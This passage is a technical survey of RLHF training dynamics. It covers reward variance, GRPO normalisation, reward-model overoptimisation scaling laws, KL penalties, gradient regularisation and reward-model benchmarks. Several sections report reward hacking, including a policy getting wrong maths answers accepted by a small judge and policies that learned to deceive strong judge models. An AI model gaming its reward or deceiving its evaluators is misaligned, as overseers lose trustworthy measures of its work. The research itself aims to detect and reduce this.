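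Yang and colleagues tested the method with two of the public reward models from the 2025 experiments, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a Pythia policy with GRPO for one pass over the prompts, using groups of eight, and repeated each run four times. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. With both reward models, the adjusted rewards led to a higher ground truth reward after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts. The paper plots these gains but does not give numerical values. The experiments provide direct evidence from learned reward models, but only for short training, and Yang and colleagues leave robustness to noisy rewards to future work.

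The theory does not explain the gain well. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment raises reward variance over all possible outputs, but it changes the rewards of only the sampled ones. With rewards between 0 and 1, the increase cannot exceed the sampled outputs' total probability. For eight answers, each with a probability of one in 1.4 billion, this limit is about six billionths. GRPO then divides the adjusted rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the extra spread within the group. Any benefit must come from the new shape of the rewards, which are now close to a pass or fail mark. Yang and colleagues note that these resemble rule-based rewards, which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1.

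### What GRPO's division does

For a tabular policy, the effect of dividing by the standard deviation $s$ of a prompt's rewards follows from the gradient formula. With exact gradients,

$$\frac{\|\nabla V\|^2}{s^2} = \sum_y \pi(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)A(y)^2}{s^2},$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage. The fraction is output $y$'s share of the reward variance, and these shares add up to one. The squared length of the normalised gradient is therefore a weighted average of the outputs' probabilities. Its upper bound is 1, whereas the bound for the ordinary gradient is $s^2$, so it no longer has to vanish when the scores lie close together.

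This division corrects the flat model's slow start in the four-output example. Without the division, ground truth reward initially rose about 25 times as fast under the ground truth as under the flat model, and about 35 times as fast under the swapped model as under the flat model. With the division, the three initial rates were nearly equal.

The result by Mahrooghi and colleagues implies that the division helps much less when the low variance comes from good outputs being rare. If one output in a million has reward 1 and the rest have −1, the normalised gradient still has a length of only about 0.001.

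GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards also enlarges reward-model error. Suppose this error has a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of two prompts, while real differences in quality spread the scores by 0.2 on the first prompt and 0.002 on the second. Quality then accounts for 99.8% of the variance on the first prompt and 4% on the second. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages are about a twentieth the size of the first's, so its errors do little damage. With the division, both prompts have advantages of the same size, even though the second's are mostly error. The division therefore restores the size of the update, but noise remains an obstacle wherever the reward model cannot distinguish between the outputs.

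*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this failure for learned reward models that score images. Two widely used ones, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give very similar scores to different images made from the same prompt. The division magnifies the small differences between these scores, which then drive most of the image generator's updates. According to the paper, this leads to reward hacking, where scores keep rising while the images get worse.

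### The division as an adaptive step size

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains the division in terms of curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, so a standard choice of step size is one over the curvature. The analysis assumes linear softmax policies, exact gradients, rewards of 1 or 0, and one correct answer per question. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, the curvature is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features.

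That formula suggests dividing by the variance, $p(1-p)$, but curvature can increase during a step. Ge and colleagues bound the curvature over the distance a normalised step can cover by $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which matches division by the standard deviation. If the gradients of different questions are orthogonal, their convergence bound for GRPO equals the bound for the ordinary gradient multiplied by 5/2 times the average standard deviation, so it is tighter when that average is below 0.4. However, the bound guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which also happens when a policy gets stuck on wrong answers.

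Their experiments compared dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and saw three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 100:** The methods performed alike. Many groups were all right or all wrong and gave no signal, and the remaining questions had similar success rates.
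- **Steps 100 to 300:** Success rates spread out, and dividing by each prompt's standard deviation pulled ahead of not dividing, by about 3 percentage points on easier questions and 7 on harder ones.
- **Steps 300 to 500:** The lead stopped growing and partly closed. The gradients of different questions had become more entangled, and accuracy on the easier questions was near its ceiling.

The table gives final accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs. The last column is for a 7-billion-parameter model trained and tested on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics graded by difficulty.

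| Division by | GSM8K, easier | GSM8K, harder | MATH level 2 | 7B model, MATH levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 | 85.4 |
| Nothing | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 | 86.1 |

The larger model already solved 68% of its training problems at the start, so few problems gave any signal, and the ones that did had similar success rates. In a single run on harder MATH problems, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation led again, scoring about 6 points higher on a separate competition test than not dividing.

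All these rewards came from checking answers, which limits the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can raise one prompt's weight relative to another's by at most a factor of 1.5. A learned reward model can give scores that are arbitrarily close together, so the factor has no such limit. The results for checked answers are therefore weak evidence about whether the division is safe in RLHF.

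Dividing by the batch's standard deviation avoids this risk, because prompts with nearly equal scores keep their small weight. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses this version in its training recipe, ScaleRL, which also discards prompts whose rewards are all equal.

### Adding noise to the rewards

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number with mean zero to each reward before GRPO computes the advantages, so groups with identical rewards no longer have zero advantages. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 89.1% to 90.8% on GSM8K and from 48.0% to 52.6% on MATH. The method also reached an accuracy in about 1,000 steps that standard GRPO did not match in 9,000. Earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models, so the team also tested Llama and Mistral models, which improved too. Too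 much noise reduced the benefit.

Wei and colleagues justify the method by adding the noise's variance to the reward variance in Razin and colleagues' bound on training time. But that bound assumes a fixed reward for each output. Noise drawn afresh each time averages out for every output, so it changes neither the exact gradient nor the training time under gradient flow. It only raises the variance of the gradient estimates, as Wei and colleagues state in another proposition.

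When all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO divides the noise added to their rewards by the noise's standard deviation, so even tiny noise produces advantages of ordinary size with random signs. The resulting updates average to zero. They may help a policy leave a flat region, but they carry no information about which answers are better.

In the only test of ReDit in the RLHF setting, scores from a reward model trained on human preferences replaced the pass or fail marks, and the added noise had no discernible effect on training speed or final performance. A learned reward model seldom gives exactly equal scores, so its groups already had nonzero advantages. The gains from ReDit are therefore evidence about pass or fail marks, not about learned reward models.

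### Choosing prompts by reward variance

Developers can also keep the rewards unchanged and train more often on prompts whose sampled answers receive different rewards. *MMR1* scores each prompt by $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, and adds a smaller term for the diversity of the written reasoning. It samples half of each batch in proportion to this score and the other half uniformly, so that training still covers the whole dataset. It updates the scores regularly because a prompt's rewards vary less as the model learns to solve it.

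The method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 51.8 with plain GRPO to 52.9. In separate tests with fewer samples per prompt, changing the method's settings moved the average between 50.9 and 52.3, so the gain is about as large as the effect of tuning. Mahrooghi and colleagues also reported gains from choosing questions by predicted standard deviation.

Ge and colleagues propose a version that combines selection with GRPO's division. It draws prompt $i$ with a probability proportional to the standard deviation $s_i$ of its rewards and then divides its gradient by $s_i$. If $V_i$ is the expected reward on prompt $i$, the average update is

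$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla V_i}{s_i} = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i \nabla V_i.$$

The two factors cancel, so the average update points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. Prompts with little variance rarely enter a batch, and the division does not give them extra weight overall. On MATH problems, the 7B model reached 87.1% with this version, against 86.1% without division or selection.

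*MMR1* states its theory for a learned reward model, but all of these experiments used answers that a program could check. For such answers, high variance means the policy gets a question right about half the time. With a learned reward model, high variance may instead mean that its errors are large. The variance of RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four public reward models, would be a poor guide to which prompts are worth training on. Selection also adds no signal to the prompts it leaves out. If the reward model cannot separate good from bad answers to medical questions, for example, training would include fewer of those questions.

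### Training the reward model to separate outputs

Razin and colleagues suggest asking for larger gaps when fitting the reward model, though they did not test this. Meta had used such a margin for Llama 2 in 2023, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

Llama 2's margin $m$ was larger when annotators had judged the preferred answer much better than the other. For a single pair that many people compare, a fixed margin of 1 raises the best-fitting reward gap from 0.1 to 0.19, from 1 to 1.65 and from 3 to 3.96. Much of this increase is scaling that disappears when developers normalise the rewards, although small gaps grow by a larger percentage than big ones. Llama 2's variable margin barely widens the gap for near-ties, because the margin there is small or zero. This avoids inflating differences that annotators hardly noticed, but it does little to strengthen the signal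 for a policy whose likely outputs are all similar in quality.

A margin also acts only on the pairs in the training data. If these come from other models, the margin may widen gaps between outputs that the policy never produces. In the Pythia-2.8B experiments, training reward models on the policy's own answers instead of other models' answers doubled reward variance. It also raised on-policy accuracy, so at least some of the added variance reflected real differences.

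Razin and colleagues also remark that combining several reward models may make a flat landscape less likely, because one model may separate outputs that another scores alike. They did not measure this effect. The benefit of averaging is limited because the standard deviation of an average never exceeds the average of the members' standard deviations. If one of five models has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a prompt and the others give constant scores, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the prompt keeps some signal but less than the first model alone would provide.

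Averaging several reward models may be useful for reducing their errors. Suppose five models share a signal with standard deviation 0.1, and each adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.2. A single model then has a variance of 0.05, of which 20% is signal. The average of the five has a variance of only 0.018, but 56% of it is signal. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the lower variance does not matter, and the higher share of signal remains. However, reward models trained on the same preference data tend to share errors, which averaging does not remove.

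## Reward hacking and the shape of the optimum

A stronger training signal brings the policy to high-scoring outputs sooner, including those that score highly only because the reward model is wrong. In the Pythia experiments by Razin and colleagues, ground truth reward levelled off and sometimes fell after a few epochs. In long runs, the reward model's errors matter more than how fast the policy learns, and the result depends on how far the policy moves and where it ends up.

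### How ground truth reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The team used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. They plotted the gain in ground truth reward, $R$, against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

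$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ have separate values for each method. For best-of-N, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how soon the curve bends down. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ when $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ is the gain at $d=1$. The gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

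Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for $N$ up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for $N$ up to 60,000.

They interpret the constants through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Noise in the proxy affects $\alpha$. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions with equal variance, the true reward rises by only half a point for each point gained in proxy reward. This kind of noise slows the gain in true reward but never reverses it.

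The reversal probably comes from outputs unlike the reward model's training data, which would also explain most of $\beta$. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models had almost the same $\alpha$ but a steadily smaller $\beta$. Adding more comparisons also helped beyond about 2,000, but the team found no simple formula for the effect of data.

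Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the ground truth. The best-of-N formula, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so these data confirm that quality rises and then falls, but not that the curve has a logarithmic term.

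Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the effect of refitting the reward model. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds with a fresh reward model each time, and the constants stay the same, the final gain increases by $\beta d\log k$. Going from one round to two should then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with each round narrowing the gap between proxy and ground truth reward by less and less. That experiment restarted the policy from the finetuned model in every round, so it does not test the formula.

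The effect of data got a formula in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

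where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit has two parts:

- **Divergence:** A policy within a divergence $K$ of one that ignores rewards can average at most $s\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. This explains the square root in the earlier curves.
- **Data:** The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws is about $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

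A developer should therefore let the divergence grow roughly like $\log(pM)$, because the data don't support further movement. More data raises this limit very slowly, since doubling it takes about a million relevant comparisons instead of a thousand.

In this theory, the gain in true reward levels off but doesn't fall. The ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and a policy trained on it gains, on average, exactly what the proxy predicts. This suggests that the fall in real experiments comes from reward models that extrapolate badly, not from a shortage of data alone.

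To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the KL-penalised optimum. They did not train a policy by gradient steps, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning itself.

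Newer models show the same rise and fall. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GRPO to train policies against language models that scored their answers, and treated a much larger model's scores as the ground truth. When the training judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the larger model's scores fell, even with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

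Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to deceive strong judges, including one used in a public benchmark. The larger model gave these policies high scores, so the problem seemed solved until the team read the outputs. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once policies could actively exploit the reward model. In any experiment that uses a strong model as the ground truth, a policy may learn to fool that model too.

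### The KL penalty as a practical safeguard

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. Ground-truth reward at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy.

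A KL penalty can still greatly reduce reward hacking. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a well-tuned KL penalty with an entropy bonus when maximising the reward model's score. Training with the penalty stayed stable, while training with the bonus led to severe reward hacking in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reached similar divergences without immediate collapse, so a divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

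In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compare the effect of a KL penalty under two ways of grading answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. When a small language model judged the answers, a Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy ended at 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy reached 55.5%. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

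The KL penalty therefore helps when training without it would produce a worse policy than those close to the initial model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes the same point about imperfect answer checkers. In one of its experiments, training had been reducing how often the policy gave wrong answers that the checker accepts. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards the initial model's mix of accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

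### Why a flat optimum may mean an accurate reward

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the reward model is accurate where the policy ends up. Ackermann and colleagues propose steering training towards flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly reduce expected proxy reward. They argue in three steps that the reward model is more likely to be accurate there.

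1. Penalising the length of the gradient during training favours flat maxima. This is a familiar result from supervised learning.
2. At a flat maximum, similar outputs get similar scores. The proof treats an output as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the parameters. A small parameter change shifts all outputs slightly. If no such shift costs much reward, the reward cannot be steep around the mean.
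3. If the true reward varies smoothly, a big difference in score between two similar outputs must be an error.

The third step leads to a bound. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so outputs within a distance $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two outputs sampled from the policy are this close together and yet differ in proxy reward by more than $c$, where $c>L\delta$. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's outputs then exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

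$$2\,\big(\sigma(c)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

For each such pair, the true probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring output is at most $\sigma(L\delta)$, but the reward model assigns it a probability above $\sigma(c)$. By a standard inequality, the excess loss on the pair is at least twice the square of the gap between the two probabilities. For example, if $L\delta=0.2$ and $c=3$, the two bounds are about 55% and 95%, so each sharp pair has an excess loss of at least 0.32. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the average excess loss is at least 0.032.

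The second step is weaker than it sounds. The proof bounds the steepness of the proxy at the mean output by

$$\frac{\ell}{D}+\frac{bD}{2}+b\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the largest drop in expected reward when the mean output shifts by up to $D$, $b$ limits how quickly the proxy's slope can change, and $Z$ is the policy's random deviation from its mean. A flatter maximum reduces only the first term. Because the last term remains, the theorem rules out only differences that are steep compared with the policy's spread.

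The argument also cannot prove a reward model right. Sharp differences prove that it is wrong, but a reward model that gives every output the same score is perfectly flat and no better than chance. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against maxima that are flat and wrong, and that distance is hard to define for the discrete text that language models produce. A distance based on meaning might suit essays, but in mathematics a single changed digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

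### Penalising the gradient and resetting the reference

In terms of the expected proxy reward $V(\theta)$, gradient regularisation maximises

$$V(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2.$$

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty does not distinguish sharp peaks from flat ones there. It does on the slopes, where, at the same distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has a gradient ten times as large and a penalty a hundred times as large.

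Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives of a network with billions of parameters. The team instead computes two ordinary gradients and uses their difference. With $g_1=\nabla V(\theta)$ and $g_2=\nabla V(\theta-\varepsilon g_1)$, the update follows

$$g_1+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1).$$

The second gradient comes from a point slightly downhill. When $\gamma=\varepsilon$, as in the mathematics experiments, the update is $g_2$. Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so computing the second adds little time. In one set-up, sampling took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularisation lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

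Reference resets are an indirect way to reach flat regions. Every few hundred steps, the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty. According to the closed-form optimum, this should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Each fully optimised round multiplies an output's weight by $e^{r_{\mathrm P}/\lambda}$, so $k$ rounds multiply it by $e^{k r_{\mathrm P}/\lambda}$, as would a single round with coefficient $\lambda/k$.

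Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on the TL;DR task of summarising Reddit posts, with a strong reward model as the ground truth. After about 1,200 steps, a run with $\lambda=0.3$ and regular resets had roughly the same proxy reward as a run with $\lambda=0.06$ and no resets, as the formula predicts, but a clearly higher ground truth reward. The final win rate against human-written summaries rose from 62% to 78% for a Pythia policy with 1 billion parameters, while the largest Qwen policy stayed at about 82%. Lowering $\lambda$ gradually during training helped, but less than resets.

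The route training takes therefore affects ground truth reward even when the theoretical optimum is the same. Between resets, the gradient first grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs fell as the gradient shrank. This fits the theory about flatness, but it is only a correlation. Resets also keep the policy near the good region it has just found, and Ackermann and colleagues suggest this as a reason resets work better than gradually weakening the penalty.

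For the main test of explicit regularisation, the team trained Qwen policies on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference answers, in percent.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
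| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The team ran the whole process three times for the 1.5B model, including reward model training. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best.

The gap was larger on GSM8K with the small judge, where the 1.5B policy reached 67.8% with gradient regularisation and 55.5% with the KL penalty. The team did not tune either method's strength for the mathematics runs, so a better KL coefficient might narrow that gap.

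### Flat starts and flat endings

Flatness seems to be a good sign here, although it was a problem in the analysis of reward variance, because a policy whose outputs all score alike learns slowly. The two findings concern different parts of the landscape. Low reward variance flattens the region where training starts, while Ackermann and colleagues study the region where it ends, after proxy reward has risen.

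As the earlier S-shaped curve showed, a developer cannot tell these places apart by the length of the gradient alone and also needs to look at the reward already gained.

The two findings also concern different pairs of outputs. Reward variance depends on how scores differ across everything the policy is likely to write for a prompt, while sharpness depends on how they differ between outputs that are nearly the same. A good reward model can have high reward variance and low sharpness if it scores good answers well above bad ones and gives two paraphrases of the same answer nearly equal scores.

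Gradient regularisation probably does little harm when training starts in a flat region of the objective, but it cannot help training leave that region. Its correction is the curvature times the gradient, and Razin and colleagues showed that both vanish when reward variance is low.

A small gradient at the end of training is still weak evidence by itself that the policy is good. Without a KL penalty, a tabular policy's gradient shrinks to zero as its probability concentrates on the highest-scoring output, whether that output is excellent or terrible. In their experiments, Ackermann and colleagues did not see training settle on a flat but wrong maximum, but they did see the gradient grow just as a policy began to exploit the small judge. A sudden rise in the gradient late in training may therefore be more useful as a warning than a small gradient is as reassurance.

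### Discounting advantages that could easily change sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) decide how far to trust each sampled answer instead of looking for flat regions. The sign of an answer's advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model would have to change for that sign to flip.

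A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the features in its last layer. For answer $j$ in a group, let $h_j$ be the feature vector, $\bar h$ the group's average and $A_j$ the advantage. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\varepsilon$ changes the advantage by at most $\varepsilon\|h_j-\bar h\|$. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},$$

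and the method multiplies each advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 1 from the average features and the other at a distance of 4. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.125. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −0.6, so training encourages the first answer and discourages the second. In practice, the team sets $\varepsilon$ so that between 10% and 50% of the answers in a batch get a negative multiplier.

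The table gives win rates in per cent against reference answers, as judged by the model that supplied the preferences. The baseline is GRPO without division by the standard deviation. BSPO discourages outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, and AdvPO lowers rewards where the reward model's estimated uncertainty is high.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
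|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings and took no longer per step than GRPO. In the sixth, it was slightly behind plain GRPO and far behind BSPO. Its lead was small for the 3B models. On AlpacaFarm, plain GRPO left the policy worse than before training, and SignCert-PO prevented this.

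The largest gain, from 21% to 60% for Pythia 1B, depends partly on when training stops. Plain GRPO peaked at 56% before reward hacking set in, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62%. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore lose only about 6 points by using GRPO, but finding that point requires ground truth judgements. The team also used such judgements on the evaluation prompts themselves to choose every method's settings.

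Most of the improvement seems to come from discounting small advantages. A variant that ignores the features and uses only the size of the advantage reached 54% on the same task. GRPO's usual division instead enlarges small advantages when a prompt's responses have nearly equal scores.

SignCert-PO still needs the KL penalty. Ground truth reward collapsed under both GRPO and SignCert-PO when the penalty's coefficient was 0.001, but SignCert-PO did better than GRPO at 0.005 and 0.01.

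The method also cannot catch every error. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by a wide margin and the answer's features are ordinary, the sign is hard to flip and training keeps encouraging the answer. Correcting such an error takes new feedback. When Ono and colleagues retrained the reward model on the policy's own outputs during training, plain GRPO reached 58% in a single run, nearly as much as SignCert-PO achieved without retraining. Combining SignCert-PO with retraining gave 62%.

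## Evaluating reward models before training

A developer could find the best reward model by training a policy with each candidate and comparing the results, but full training runs are expensive. Most developers instead choose the model that ranks responses most accurately on a public benchmark. Several teams have tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy, and their answers range from very well to hardly at all.

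### How accuracy benchmarks work

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item pairs a preferred answer with a worse one, so random scoring gets half the items right on average. RM-Bench, from the same year, reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers to test whether a reward model responds to their content.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) object in *RewardBench 2* that RewardBench takes its prompts from tests that developers also run on finished language models. This overlap can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so random scoring picks the good one only 25% of the time.

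| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer bad |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors, according to two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program checks |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that a model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
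| Ties | 102 | It is wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. Ties is also the only domain where the size of the reward gaps matters, because part of its score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

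Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of the drop occurs because RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model ranks a good answer above three bad ones, while RewardBench uses only one bad answer. A model that ranks the good answer above each bad one with probability 90%, independently, ranks it above all three only 73% of the time.

Ranking reward models by a single score assumes that the same reward model is best for training every policy, that the benchmark resembles the training prompts and outputs, and that every misranking does equal harm. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model can differ between policies, and Shang and colleagues showed that some misrankings are harmless. How much these assumptions matter in practice depends on how well benchmark scores predict the results of real training runs.

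### Evidence that accuracy is a poor guide

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reward models of moderate accuracy produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The team used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They varied accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. Moderate accuracy gave the best result on all three tasks, which the team attributes to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

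The evidence for this paradox is weak because other reward models judged the policies, with accuracies of 78%, 70% and 71% on the three tasks. These judges were only about one percentage point more accurate than the best reward models under test. Chance could also produce the pattern, because if ten reward models were equally good for training and only noise separated their results, the most accurate one would produce the best-rated policy only one time in ten.

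Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a positive but loose connection. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model in turn served as the ground truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, with best-of-N and with PPO without a KL penalty. For each pair, they measured

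$$\frac{J_{\mathrm G}(\pi_{\mathrm P})-J_{\mathrm G}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{J_{\mathrm G}(\pi_{\mathrm G})-J_{\mathrm G}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $J_{\mathrm G}$ is the expected ground truth reward without a penalty, $\pi_{\mathrm P}$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi_{\mathrm G}$ is the policy optimised against the ground truth. A value of 0.8 means that the proxy achieved 80% of the gain that the ground truth reward would have brought.

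The Spearman correlation between this share and accuracy on RewardBench prompts was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Another reported rank correlation implies that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO.

In the simplest case, accuracy would determine the result of best-of-N exactly. Suppose that the proxy reward is the ground truth plus independent noise and that both have normal distributions. If $a$ is the proxy's accuracy, its correlation with the ground truth is

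$$\rho=\sin\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not a policy. Best-of-N then achieves a share $\rho$ of the possible gain, which is 31% at an accuracy of 60%, 71% at 75% and 95% at 90%. However, Wen and colleagues found reward models with similar accuracy and quite different results, so independent noise cannot be the only kind of error. For some pairs, the ground truth reward fell as optimisation went on, which this simple model rules out.

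Their design also ties accuracy to the size of the reward gaps. If people prefer one answer 95% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is 2.9. Reversing 15% of the labels at random lowers the preference rate to 81.5% and the gap to 1.5. The less accurate reward models therefore probably gave PPO a weaker signal too, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of smaller gaps.

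### Which comparisons predict best

The predictive value of accuracy also depended on which answers the team compared. Accuracy predicted best for PPO when measured on comparisons between a top-ranked answer and a middling one, while comparisons between middling and poor answers worked better for best-of-N. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model's accuracy on excellent answers matters more.

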